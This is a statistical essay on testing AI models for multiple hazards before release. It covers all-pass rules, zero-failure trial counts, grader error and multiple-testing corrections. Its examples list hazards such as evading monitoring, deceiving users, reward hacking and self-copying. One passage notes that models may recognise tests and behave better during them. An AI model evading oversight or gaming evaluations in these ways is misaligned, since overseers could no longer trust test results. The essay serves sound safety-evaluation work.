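The same arithmetic applies when technology companies test changes to a product. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify decides whether to release a change. Success metrics are measures the change should improve, and guardrail metrics are measures it must not worsen by more than a set margin. If Spotify wants people to play more music, for instance, time spent on podcasts can be a guardrail.

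The basic rule is to release the change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. Spotify divides alpha among the success metrics, since one significant improvement is enough, but tests each guardrail at the full alpha. To limit the probability of wrongly blocking a good change to beta, it allows each metric a false-negative rate of beta/(G + 1), where G is the number of guardrails. With four success metrics, ten guardrails, an alpha of 5% and a beta of 20%, each success metric is tested at 1.25% and each guardrail at 5%, and every metric needs about 98.2% power. Without this power correction, ten independent guardrails with 80% power each would all pass less than 11% of the time.

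Dividing beta among the tests works even if they are not independent, because the chance that at least one test fails is never more than the sum of the individual chances. With forty safety tests, each needs 99.5% power instead of the 99.4% that would be enough under independence, and about 2.9 times the trials of a single test instead of 2.8. Since developers rarely know how their tests depend on each other, the extra trials seem worthwhile.

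Spotify's full rule also includes tests that start from the assumption of no harm and block the release if any metric has significantly worsened. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that these can only lower the chance of wrongly releasing a change. The extra tests also add false alarms, so Spotify divides a separate error allowance among them and corrects the power again. An AI developer could add broad screening to an all-pass rule in the same way. The only drawback would be a lower chance of releasing a good model.

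### A separate alpha for each hazard

The three-step proof uses only the alpha of the hazard that is present, so each test can have its own alpha. If the alpha is 0.1% for biological weapons and 10% for reward hacking, a model that is dangerous on biological weapons passes with probability at most 0.1%, and one that is dangerous on reward hacking passes with probability at most 10%. If both hazards are present, the smaller limit applies. Loosening the limit for one hazard doesn't require tightening another, as it would under a Bonferroni-type correction, where the individual alphas have to add up to the overall alpha.

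One way to set alpha for each hazard is to make it inversely proportional to the harm of a false clearance, assuming that the hazards are about equally likely to be present. If wrongly clearing a model for biological weapons is 100 times as bad as wrongly clearing it for reward hacking, and the alpha for reward hacking is 5%, then the alpha for biological weapons is 0.05%. At 99.4% power, the stricter limit requires only about 1.9 times as many trials under the normal approximation, though tests for very rare events need a separate calculation.

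Drug developers already set alpha according to the stakes. An early trial of relaxin, a treatment for acute heart failure, tested nine endpoints at an uncorrected one-sided alpha of 10%. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* justifies the looser error rates on the grounds that the trial was a proof of concept, meant to decide whether the treatment deserved further testing.

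Being free to set each alpha also lets a developer cheat. Suppose the developer in the example battery set alpha at 1% for the three most severe hazards, 5% for the next four and 10% for the last three. The model would fail on critical infrastructure (0.044) and on evading monitoring (0.062). With 1% for the top two, 5% for the next three and 10% for the last five, the model would pass every test. Both scales look reasonable, and someone who had seen the p-values could easily argue for the second. The developer therefore has to fix the values in advance and give a reason for each that does not refer to the model's results.

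### Whether the rule is too conservative

With two independent hazards exactly at their threshold rates, the all-pass rule clears the model with probability 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. This probability approaches zero as the number of hazards grows, and a model just inside every threshold is only slightly more likely to be cleared. Some statisticians regarded this as a defect and looked for tests with the same worst-case error but more power. In *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, Liu and Berger (1993) constructed a test that is more powerful than the standard one wherever all the required conditions hold.

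Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, show how such an improvement is possible. Take two independent tests of whether an effect differs from zero in either direction. The all-pass rule declares both effects real if both p-values are at most 0.05. The enlarged rule also declares both real if both p-values are at least 0.95, even though p-values that large mean the data show almost no sign of either effect. Its error rate is still at most 5%. If the first effect is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever the second p-value is, the enlarged rule declares both effects real for at most one interval of first p-values, and that interval is 0.05 wide.

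Wang and Owen do not recommend that anyone use this. Tests for hazards are one-sided, so they need a different construction, but the results are just as odd. In *The Emperor's New Tests*, Perlman and Wu (1999) examine two tests that Berger proposed in 1989. One can reject on results arbitrarily close to the point where every true value is exactly at its limit. The other can declare every true mean positive when every sample mean is negative. In a safety battery, this would mean clearing a model of every hazard even though every observed rate was above its threshold. Berger admitted that the second test was counterintuitive and perhaps mainly of theoretical interest. Perlman and Wu see such results as a reason not to rank tests by power alone.

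A reasonable release rule should be monotone, meaning that if it releases one model, it also releases any model whose results are at least as good on every test. Berger's 1980 report uses an older theorem by Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, no monotone rule without a random element has more power than the all-pass rule. Under those conditions, a more powerful rule could fail a model even though it had passed another with worse results on every test.

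The gain would usually be small anyway, and running more trials would help far more. In their two-test example, Wang and Owen found extra power only where the power was below or near alpha. If a similar trick raised the joint power of forty tests from 1.5% to 5%, the developer would still block 19 out of 20 safe models.

Better tests are also being developed in other fields, such as mediation analysis, which tests whether an exposure affects an outcome through an intermediate event. This requires two effects to both be present. *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis* (2021) finds that most existing tests are too conservative for some effect sizes and derives more powerful ones that keep the same limit on the error rate.

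With very many conditions, a sensible-looking rule can also require many samples. In *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) consider a vendor who claims that a classifier can meet an error limit by using at least one rule from a fixed menu to decide which inputs it declines to judge. To refute this, an auditor must show that every rule on the menu fails. The all-pass test needs no correction here, but the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to K, the number of separate score ranges that a rule may combine. In some constructed cases, an audit with extra knowledge needs a number proportional only to √K. It does this by sometimes rejecting the vendor's claim even though one of the rules appears to meet the standard on the audit data. Cieślak and Czyżewski still recommend the all-pass test for practical use.

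A developer who finds the rule too strict might want to release a model that passes most of its tests, but safety on one hazard does not offset danger on another. Under a rule that requires 39 passes out of 40, a model that always helped with biological weapons and was harmless in every other respect would almost certainly pass. A similar rule makes more sense in a drug trial like the relaxin trial, where the endpoints are different signs of the same benefit and success on most of them is good evidence that the drug works. Relaxin showed an effect on six of the nine endpoints, and *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* builds a trial design around a six-of-nine rule.

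## How many trials each test needs

The all-pass rule works only if a dangerous model rarely passes any given test and a safe model passes nearly every time. When the threshold rate is low, meeting the first requirement takes thousands of trials, and meeting the second takes thousands more.

### Tests that allow no harmful outputs

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and clears the hazard only if none of them produces a harmful output. A model exactly at the threshold rate p0 gets through one trial with probability 1 - p0 and through all n with probability (1 - p0)^n. The chance of a false clearance is therefore at most alpha if

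(1 - p0)^n ≤ alpha, which means n ≥ log(alpha) / log(1 - p0)

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and an alpha of 5%, the test needs 2,995 trials. Dividing alpha by 40 raises this to about 6,680, or 2.2 times as many. Dividing the threshold by 40 instead would take about 40 times the original 2,995, so the number of trials depends far more on the threshold than on alpha.

Engineers call this zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. Drug safety staff use a shortcut called the "rule of three". If a side effect never appeared among n patients, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators also want companies to use this rule for some side effects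 first reported after a drug goes on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are.

Tests with few trials can rule out only high rates. Eight trials, the number in Anthropic's RNA test, would rule out a success rate of 31% or more if none succeeded. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an evaluation method and found no false detections among 20 components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. That was low enough to pass because the study had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand.

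By the same arithmetic, a published negative result can be underpowered, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found several that were. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a hundred trials without a success give a p-value of 90%, so a test of that length could never show that the capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that developers readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. They also derive a sequential test that can stop early, which a later section describes.

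Bonferroni and Simes corrections have been proposed for evaluations of m capabilities. Bonferroni suits a developer who wants to declare individual capabilities absent. Simes's method compares the smallest p-value with alpha/m, the second smallest with 2 × alpha/m, and so on. In the method's basic form, a p-value below its limit rejects only the hypothesis that all m capabilities are present. As many as m - 1 of them could still be present, so the result could not justify a release. The all-pass rule needs neither correction.

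### Allowing a few harmful outputs

A test that allows no harmful outputs often blocks good models. A model with a true harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 threshold, has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a harmful output. Its chance of passing forty independent tests of this kind is about six in a million. Running more trials under the same rule lowers the chance of passing a single test further, to 51% with 6,680 trials.

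The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few harmful outputs. For k harmful outputs in n trials, the exact p-value is the same kind of sum as in the earlier test of 100 requests:

P(X ≤ k) = sum over i = 0, ..., k of C(n, i) × p0^i × (1 - p0)^(n - i)

Here X is the number of harmful outputs and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p0 at which this sum equals alpha, so the p-value is below alpha exactly when the upper bound is below the threshold. The table uses a threshold of 1 in 1,000, an alpha of 5% and a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

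| Harmful outputs allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing forty independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74.1% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 91.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97.4% | 35% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99.2% | 72% |
| 4 | 9,151 | 99.7% | 90% |

Running about three times as many trials raises the chance of passing from near zero to 90%, with the same limit on false clearances. The developer has to choose a row before testing. If they see one harmful output in 2,995 trials and then extend the test to 4,742, they get a second chance to pass, and the error limit no longer holds.

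A stricter alpha for a severe hazard is also feasible here. With an alpha of 0.05%, a test with similar power needs about 19,000 trials, roughly twice as many as in the last row, and allows six harmful outputs. A model closer to the threshold needs more trials. If its true rate were 1 in 2,000, each of the forty tests would need around 50,000 trials for a joint power of 80%. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot task. There, 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches that limit.

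### The evidential ceiling

A small p-value limits how often a dangerous model would pass, but it doesn't measure how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur proposes a measure of that, the evidential ceiling, which is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses within a given testing budget. Let p_u be an unsafe harm rate and p_s an acceptable one. A run of n prompts without a harmful response multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

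[(1 - p_u) / (1 - p_s)]^n

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a run with no unsafe responses multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.073. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, which would lower a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 43%.

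One harmful response in 520 trials can be evidence of either danger or safety, depending on which harm rates are being compared. At the lower pair of rates, it multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.54, a larger shift than a run with no harmful responses gives towards safety. At the higher pair, it favours safety, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to give about five harmful responses.

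Kaur then asks which harm rates are too low for any feasible benchmark. If a developer can run at most N prompts, wants the odds multiplied by tau or less, and considers a rate of r × p_u acceptable, the boundary is approximately

p_min = -log(tau) / (N × (1 - r))

With 100,000 prompts and both tau and r at 0.5, this gives a boundary of 1.4 in 100,000. If the unsafe rate is below that, 100,000 clean responses cannot halve the odds of danger, and Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. Requiring the odds to fall tenfold raises the boundary to 4.6 in 100,000, and comparing the unsafe model with one ten times safer lowers it to 0.8 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular hazard lies below the boundary, since the real rates are mostly unmeasured.

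Skilled attackers can distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones much better than a fixed list of prompts can. Let q1 be the chance that an attack campaign elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%. A single failed campaign then divides the odds of danger by nine. Achieving the same reduction with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, if dangerous models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. A dangerous model would survive two independent campaigns 1% of the time, compared with 81% for an acceptable one.

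If q0 were 85%, a dangerous model would still survive both campaigns 1% of the time, and an acceptable one only 2%. The attacks would break almost every model, so a pass would carry little information. Kaur therefore values the gap between the two rates (discrimination) above how often attacks work (attack success).

These benefits depend on knowing q1, and measuring it requires a reference model that definitely has the dangerous capability. The estimate of q1 will be too high if the target model recognises tests and behaves better during them. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed only one trial, and counting the messages as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

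### Making rare failures easier to observe

Repeated sampling can reveal harm that a single response per prompt misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one response to each, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

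To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample from that, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the original model's harm rate. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in harm.

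A developer should not put these estimates into the zero-event formula, because the trials are no longer simple draws from the original model. If the original model produces a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never does, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The methods seem most useful for finding prompts that need attention and for predicting whether a larger direct test is likely to pass.

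### Dividing a fixed budget

Hazards differ in severity, threshold rate and cost per trial. Severity determines alpha, as in the previous section. Alpha and the threshold rate determine the fewest trials that could clear the hazard. Multiplying that number by the cost per trial gives the least the developer must spend on testing for that hazard.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has $60,000 to test for three hazards and expects each hazard's true rate to be a tenth of its threshold.

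| | Biological weapons | Working exploits | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rate | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Alpha | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Cost per trial | $20 | $100 | $1 |
| Fewest trials that could clear it | 919 | 149 | 45 |
| Trials in the chosen plan | 1,680 | 236 | 132 |
| Harmful outputs allowed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of passing | 95% | 92% | over 99% |

Splitting the trials equally would give each hazard 495, and the model could not pass because the biological weapons test needs at least 919. Spending $20,000 on each hazard would leave the first two tests unable to allow any harmful outputs, and the model would pass all three only about 41% of the time. The plan in the table costs about $57,000 and gives an 87% chance of passing all three. It starts with the minimum number of trials for each hazard, then spends the remaining money where it most increases that chance. Reward hacking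 needs very little of the remaining money because its trials are cheap.

The three minimums add up to about $33,000. A developer with less than that has to find more money or other evidence, or leave at least one hazard uncleared.

Most published methods for dividing a test budget have other goals. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs trials towards scenarios likely to reveal serious failures. In its experiments, 24 of 70 scenarios never failed. Equal allocation gave those scenarios 34% of the trials, while the risk-aware method gave them about 5% at budgets of up to 300 trials. That is sensible for finding faults, but clearing a hazard requires trials without a failure. Choosing scenarios because they fail also distorts the measured failure rate unless the developer corrects for it.

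Neyman allocation, another common method, aims to estimate one overall average precisely by giving more trials to groups with more variable results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) warns that this can neglect small or low-variance groups that matter for safety, and recommends a minimum quota for each group. The best allocation depends on the goal even when safety is not a concern. In a simulation with 400 evaluation units, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) found that sampling groups in proportion to their share of use gave a less precise estimate of the average than sampling them equally.

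### Clustered prompts

The formulas above assume independent trials. Responses to the same prompt, or to prompts built from one template, tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of responses by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × rho

Here m is the number of responses per cluster, and rho is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if responses in a cluster are no more alike than responses from different clusters and 1 if they are identical. With 25 responses per cluster and a rho of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

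Measured correlations can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and found a rho of 0.258. Its 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Collecting more responses per prompt could not raise that figure above 120/0.258, or 465. A safety test with the same clustering would need about 17,700 responses to match 2,995 independent trials, so writing new prompts usually helps more than repeating old ones.

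Large clusters increase the required number of trials the most. In one comparison of two models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated that 432 questions would be enough if they were independent, but 13,621 would be needed after allowing for similarity within the benchmark's 14 subjects, which averaged about 859 questions each. The effective sample size also depends on how a cluster is defined. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold.

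Whether a developer needs the correction depends on the claim being made. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on all similar items. New responses to the same prompts are useful data for a claim about the fixed benchmark. A release decision usually requires at least a claim about all similar items, and often one about real use as well, which is one reason to simulate deployment.

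A run with no harmful responses gives no basis for estimating rho. A cautious approach is to count prompts instead of responses, treating a prompt as a failure if any response to it is harmful. If all 2,400 responses to 120 prompts were harmless, the upper bound would be 2.5%, compared with 0.12% if every response were counted. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the harm rate to vary between prompts.

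Developers also need to publish the unit they counted, such as prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but gave only the number of prompts, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

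### Grader error

Large tests usually rely on another AI model to grade the responses. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged rate = f + (s - f) × true harm rate

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to convert a threshold for the true rate into one for the flagged rate. Without the conversion, unsafe systems can pass because the grader misses harmful responses. If a grader never flags harmless responses but catches only one harmful response in five, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 produces a flagged rate of 1 in 5,000. Ruling out that true rate then takes about 15,000 clean trials instead of 2,995.

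*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similarly weak grader, used on AI agents that handle transactions. The paper argues that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate of harm unless people have independently checked some responses. The check has to include responses the grader passed, since those contain the harm it missed.

False flags cause the opposite problem. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, a perfectly harmless model gets through 2,995 trials without a flag only 5% of the time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem at Pinterest, where violations are rare. If the true violation rate and the false flag rate are both 0.1%, about half of flags are wrong. When there are few flags, people can review each one and remove the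 mistakes.

With many flags, the developer can instead solve the equation for the true rate, using human labels to estimate s and f. But because those estimates are uncertain, the test cannot exclude rates below a certain level. The grader chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures resistance to attacks, missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. If a developer estimates f for such a grader from 1,000 harmless responses labelled by people, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. By the formula of Feng and colleagues, a perfectly harmless model would then not usually pass at a threshold below about 5%, even with unlimited AI-graded responses.

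Lowering that floor to 1% would take about 30,000 human-labelled harmless responses. People could instead grade 299 responses themselves and, if all were harmless, rule out a rate of 1%. Feng and colleagues also find that an AI grader improves on human grading alone only when it is accurate enough, and they warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare. For rare hazards, an AI grader therefore seems more useful for choosing which responses people review than for replacing human reviewers.

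Asking the same AI grader to rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. High agreement between the grader and people does not make the results reliable either. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on raw AI scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends using a set of human labels to correct the statistical test itself.

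When several tests share a grader, its errors can weaken all of them. If a developer believes that the grader catches all harmful responses but it catches only half, a model that responds harmfully at the threshold rate of 1 in 1,000 passes a 2,995-trial test 22% of the time instead of 5%. The same is true of every other test that uses the grader.

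## Reporting a separate verdict for each hazard

The all-pass rule gives one verdict for the whole battery. In the example, it blocks release because of a single p-value of 0.062 and leaves the other nine hazards without a verdict. A developer may want to publish a separate verdict for each hazard, and would then need to account for the number of tests.

### When separate verdicts need a correction

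If the developer publishes a table that lists each hazard as cleared or not cleared, different people might act on different rows. A chemical company might let its staff use the model because chemical weapons are listed as cleared, and an electricity company might connect it to its control systems because attacks on critical infrastructure are listed as cleared. Each false clearance can then do harm by itself, whereas under the all-pass rule a false clearance does no harm if another test blocks the release. If all ten hazards were present and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false clearance.

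The same problem arises when success on any one test is enough. The FDA describes a burn drug that might speed healing or reduce scarring, where either effect alone would matter to patients.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) considers how an organisation can decide which AI answers to release without human review. One model proposes an answer and another scores it, and the first can then try again. Each candidate release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. For each rule, the null hypothesis is that the error rate among released answers is at or above a tolerance, such as 5%. Experts check a sample of answers, and the organisation adopts whichever approved rule releases the most, so one false approval can put a rule with too high an error rate into use.

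The tests also share data, because one expert's judgment can count for several rules with the same minimum score. Cho and Sun therefore use a weighted form of Holm's procedure, described below, which allows for any dependence between the tests. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts checked more answers, and about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

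### Three procedures

With ten hazards and an overall alpha of 5%, the Bonferroni correction clears a hazard if its p-value is at most 0.5%, a tenth of the overall alpha. The chance of wrongly clearing one or more hazards is then at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to 5% and the developer fixes them in advance. The FDA suggests considering clinical importance and the likelihood of success when setting them. An important endpoint in a drug trial may deserve a larger share because that makes success easier, but in a safety battery a larger share makes a false clearance more likely, so the most severe hazards should get the smallest shares. If the developer gives 0.2% to each of the three most severe hazards and splits the other 4.4% equally among the rest, the procedure clears biological weapons, self-copying and working exploits.

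Holm's procedure relaxes the limit after each success:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with alpha/m, and clear that hazard if the p-value is within the limit.
3. Compare the next with alpha/(m - 1), the one after with alpha/(m - 2), and so on, until the largest faces the full alpha.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and leave that hazard and all later ones uncleared.

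Hochberg's procedure uses the same limits but starts from the largest p-value. If the largest p-value is at most alpha, the procedure clears every hazard. If not, it compares the second largest with alpha/2, the third largest with alpha/3, and so on. It stops at the first p-value within its limit and clears the corresponding hazard and every hazard with a smaller p-value.

| Hazard | p-value | Holm and Hochberg limit | Bonferroni (limit 0.0050) | Holm | Hochberg |
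|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to outside computers | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Help with biological weapons | 0.0019 | 0.0056 | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Writing working exploits | 0.0052 | 0.0063 | no | cleared | cleared |
| Help with chemical weapons | 0.0061 | 0.0071 | no | cleared | cleared |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 0.0090 | 0.0083 | no | no | cleared |
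| Deceiving users | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | no | no | cleared |
| Sabotage of safety research | 0.021 | 0.0125 | no | no | no |
| Reward hacking | 0.028 | 0.0167 | no | no | no |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | 0.044 | 0.0250 | no | no | no |
| Evading monitoring | 0.062 | 0.0500 | no | no | no |

Bonferroni clears two hazards, Holm four and Hochberg six. Holm's procedure works down the table and stops before clearing hidden instructions, because the p-value of 0.0090 is above the limit of 0.0083. Hochberg's procedure works up from the bottom until it reaches deceiving users, where the p-value of 0.0099 is just below the limit of 0.0100. It clears that hazard and every hazard above it, including hidden instructions, even though the p-value for hidden instructions is above its own limit.

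Holm's procedure never clears fewer hazards than equal-weighted Bonferroni, and it remains valid under any dependence between the tests. The FDA still sees a use for Bonferroni when a company wants to keep more power for its secondary endpoints.

Hochberg's procedure clears at least as many hazards as Holm's, but it relies on assumptions about how the tests are correlated. According to the FDA, it controls the error rate for independent tests and for some positively correlated ones. In simulations, it usually controlled the rate for positively correlated tests but failed for some negatively correlated ones. With two tests, the worst possible dependence raises the family-wise error rate from 5% to 7.5%. Negative correlation could arise in a safety battery if a grader had to file each bad transcript under a single hazard, because a transcript filed under deception could not also count as reward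 hacking.

### Why Holm's limits can grow

Closed testing, a general method that considers every possible set of hazards, justifies relaxing the limit after each success. For each set, the combined null hypothesis is that all the hazards in it are present. The developer clears a hazard only after rejecting, at level alpha, the combined null hypothesis of every set that contains it. Ten hazards form 1,023 sets, and each hazard belongs to 512 of them.

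The hazards that are really present form one of these sets. To clear any of them, the developer would have to reject the combined null hypothesis for that set. Since that hypothesis is true, the probability of wrongly clearing any hazard is at most alpha.

Holm's procedure is closed testing with a Bonferroni test for each set. The developer rejects the combined null hypothesis for a set of k hazards if its smallest p-value is at most alpha/k. Sorting the p-values first reduces the 1,023 tests to at most ten. In the example, the six hazards with the largest p-values form a set whose smallest p-value is 0.0090, which is above 5%/6. The test cannot reject the hypothesis that all six are present, so Holm's procedure clears none of them. It does clear chemical weapons, because the test rejects the combined null hypothesis for every set that contains them. The narrowest margin is for the set of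 seven made up of chemical weapons and those six, where the smallest p-value is 0.0061, which is below 5%/7.

Hochberg's procedure is a slightly conservative shortcut for closed testing with Simes's method. Simes's method can reject because of any p-value in a set, not only the smallest. In the same set of six, it compares the second-smallest p-value, 0.0099, with 2 × 0.05/6, or about 0.017, and rejects. Hochberg's procedure needs assumptions about dependence among the p-values because Simes's method does.

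### One changed result

If the test for evading monitoring had given a p-value of 0.049 instead of 0.062, the all-pass rule would allow the model's release, and Hochberg's procedure would clear all ten hazards at its first comparison. Bonferroni would still clear only two, and Holm four. The developer could then release the model as free of all ten hazards, while a table made with Holm's procedure from the same data would leave six uncleared.

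The all-pass rule can use a looser limit on each test than Holm's procedure because it gives up partial verdicts. It can make a false clearance only when all ten tests pass, and the three-step proof given earlier shows that the chance of this is at most 5% for any dangerous model. Holm's procedure can clear one hazard and leave nine open. A model with all ten hazards therefore has ten chances to produce a false clearance, and the limits must be strict enough to cover them all.

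If the system passes all ten tests under the all-pass rule, the developer may list all ten hazards as cleared, with at most a 5% chance that the list contains an error. If it fails any test, the developer may list none. Applying the all-pass rule first and falling back on Holm's procedure if that fails never clears more hazards than Hochberg's procedure does, so this combination is valid for independent tests. Under the worst form of dependence, however, its chance of a false clearance with ten tests rises to 9.5%. A developer that knows little about the dependence between its tests therefore has to choose one procedure before seeing the results.

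### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which errors rarely coincide. When tests share items or models, their errors often do coincide, and a less strict limit is enough. Resampling methods estimate that limit from the data. In a comparison of several models on the same questions, a basic version works like this:

1. Calculate a test statistic for each pair of models, such as the difference in average score divided by its standard error.
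2. Create an artificial data set with no real differences, for instance by randomly swapping the models' scores within each question. Keeping each question's scores together preserves the correlation.
3. Recalculate all the statistics and record the largest.
4. Repeat this many times. The threshold for every pair is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of the artificial data sets.

The Westfall-Young procedure swaps scores in this way, while Romano-Wolf usually draws questions at random with replacement. Both can then relax the threshold after each rejection, as Holm's procedure does. For ten one-sided tests, Bonferroni requires a z value of 2.58. The threshold would fall to about 2.1 if every pair of statistics had a correlation of 0.9, and to 1.645 if all ten were identical.

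The FDA warns that these methods usually need large samples and often need simulations to check that they control the error rate. Errors can become more frequent if the groups being compared have differently shaped data distributions.

Arawjo tested eleven strategies, including no correction, for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared 3 to 20 models on 15 to 1,000 shared items, with a target family-wise error rate of 5%. Power here means how often the truly best model differed significantly from every other model.

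| Correction | Error rate, pass/fail scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Error rate, continuous scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

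The most powerful of these methods had only about two percentage points more power than plain Bonferroni. Westfall-Young reached an error rate of 6.9% with 50 pass/fail items, and took nearly 40 times as long to run as Romano-Wolf on continuous scores. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure when there are fewer items or when any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures.

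Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. If a developer compares three models and finds that A and B differ, model C cannot be equal to both, so at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. The next comparison can therefore use the full alpha instead of half of it.

These gains mostly disappear when a developer wants to clear rare hazards. The zero-failure test and its variants in the previous section allow at most four harmful outputs, fewer than the five that Arawjo requires for Romano-Wolf. Resampling from 2,995 harmless responses produces only more harmless responses, so it cannot show how much the result might vary. Shaffer's procedure does not help either, because the presence of one hazard usually has no logical bearing on whether another is present. Without such links it is the same as Holm's procedure, which seems the best default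 for clearing rare hazards. Resampling is suited to comparing several models on average scores or common failures.

### Building simultaneous bounds

A list of verdicts is useful only to readers who accept the developer's threshold rates. With simultaneous upper bounds on the hazard rates, readers can apply their own thresholds. The simplest way to calculate these bounds is again to divide alpha among the hazards. For 95% joint confidence across m hazards, the developer calculates each bound with confidence 1 - 0.05/m. Each bound falls below the true rate with probability at most 0.05/m, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%, even if the test results are dependent.

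If every test produces no harmful outputs in 1,000 independent trials, each bound is

1 - (0.05/m)^(1/1000)

This gives a bound of 0.30% for a single hazard, 0.53% for each of ten and 0.67% for each of forty. The bounds in a joint statement about forty hazards are therefore only 2.2 times as high as the bound for a single hazard.

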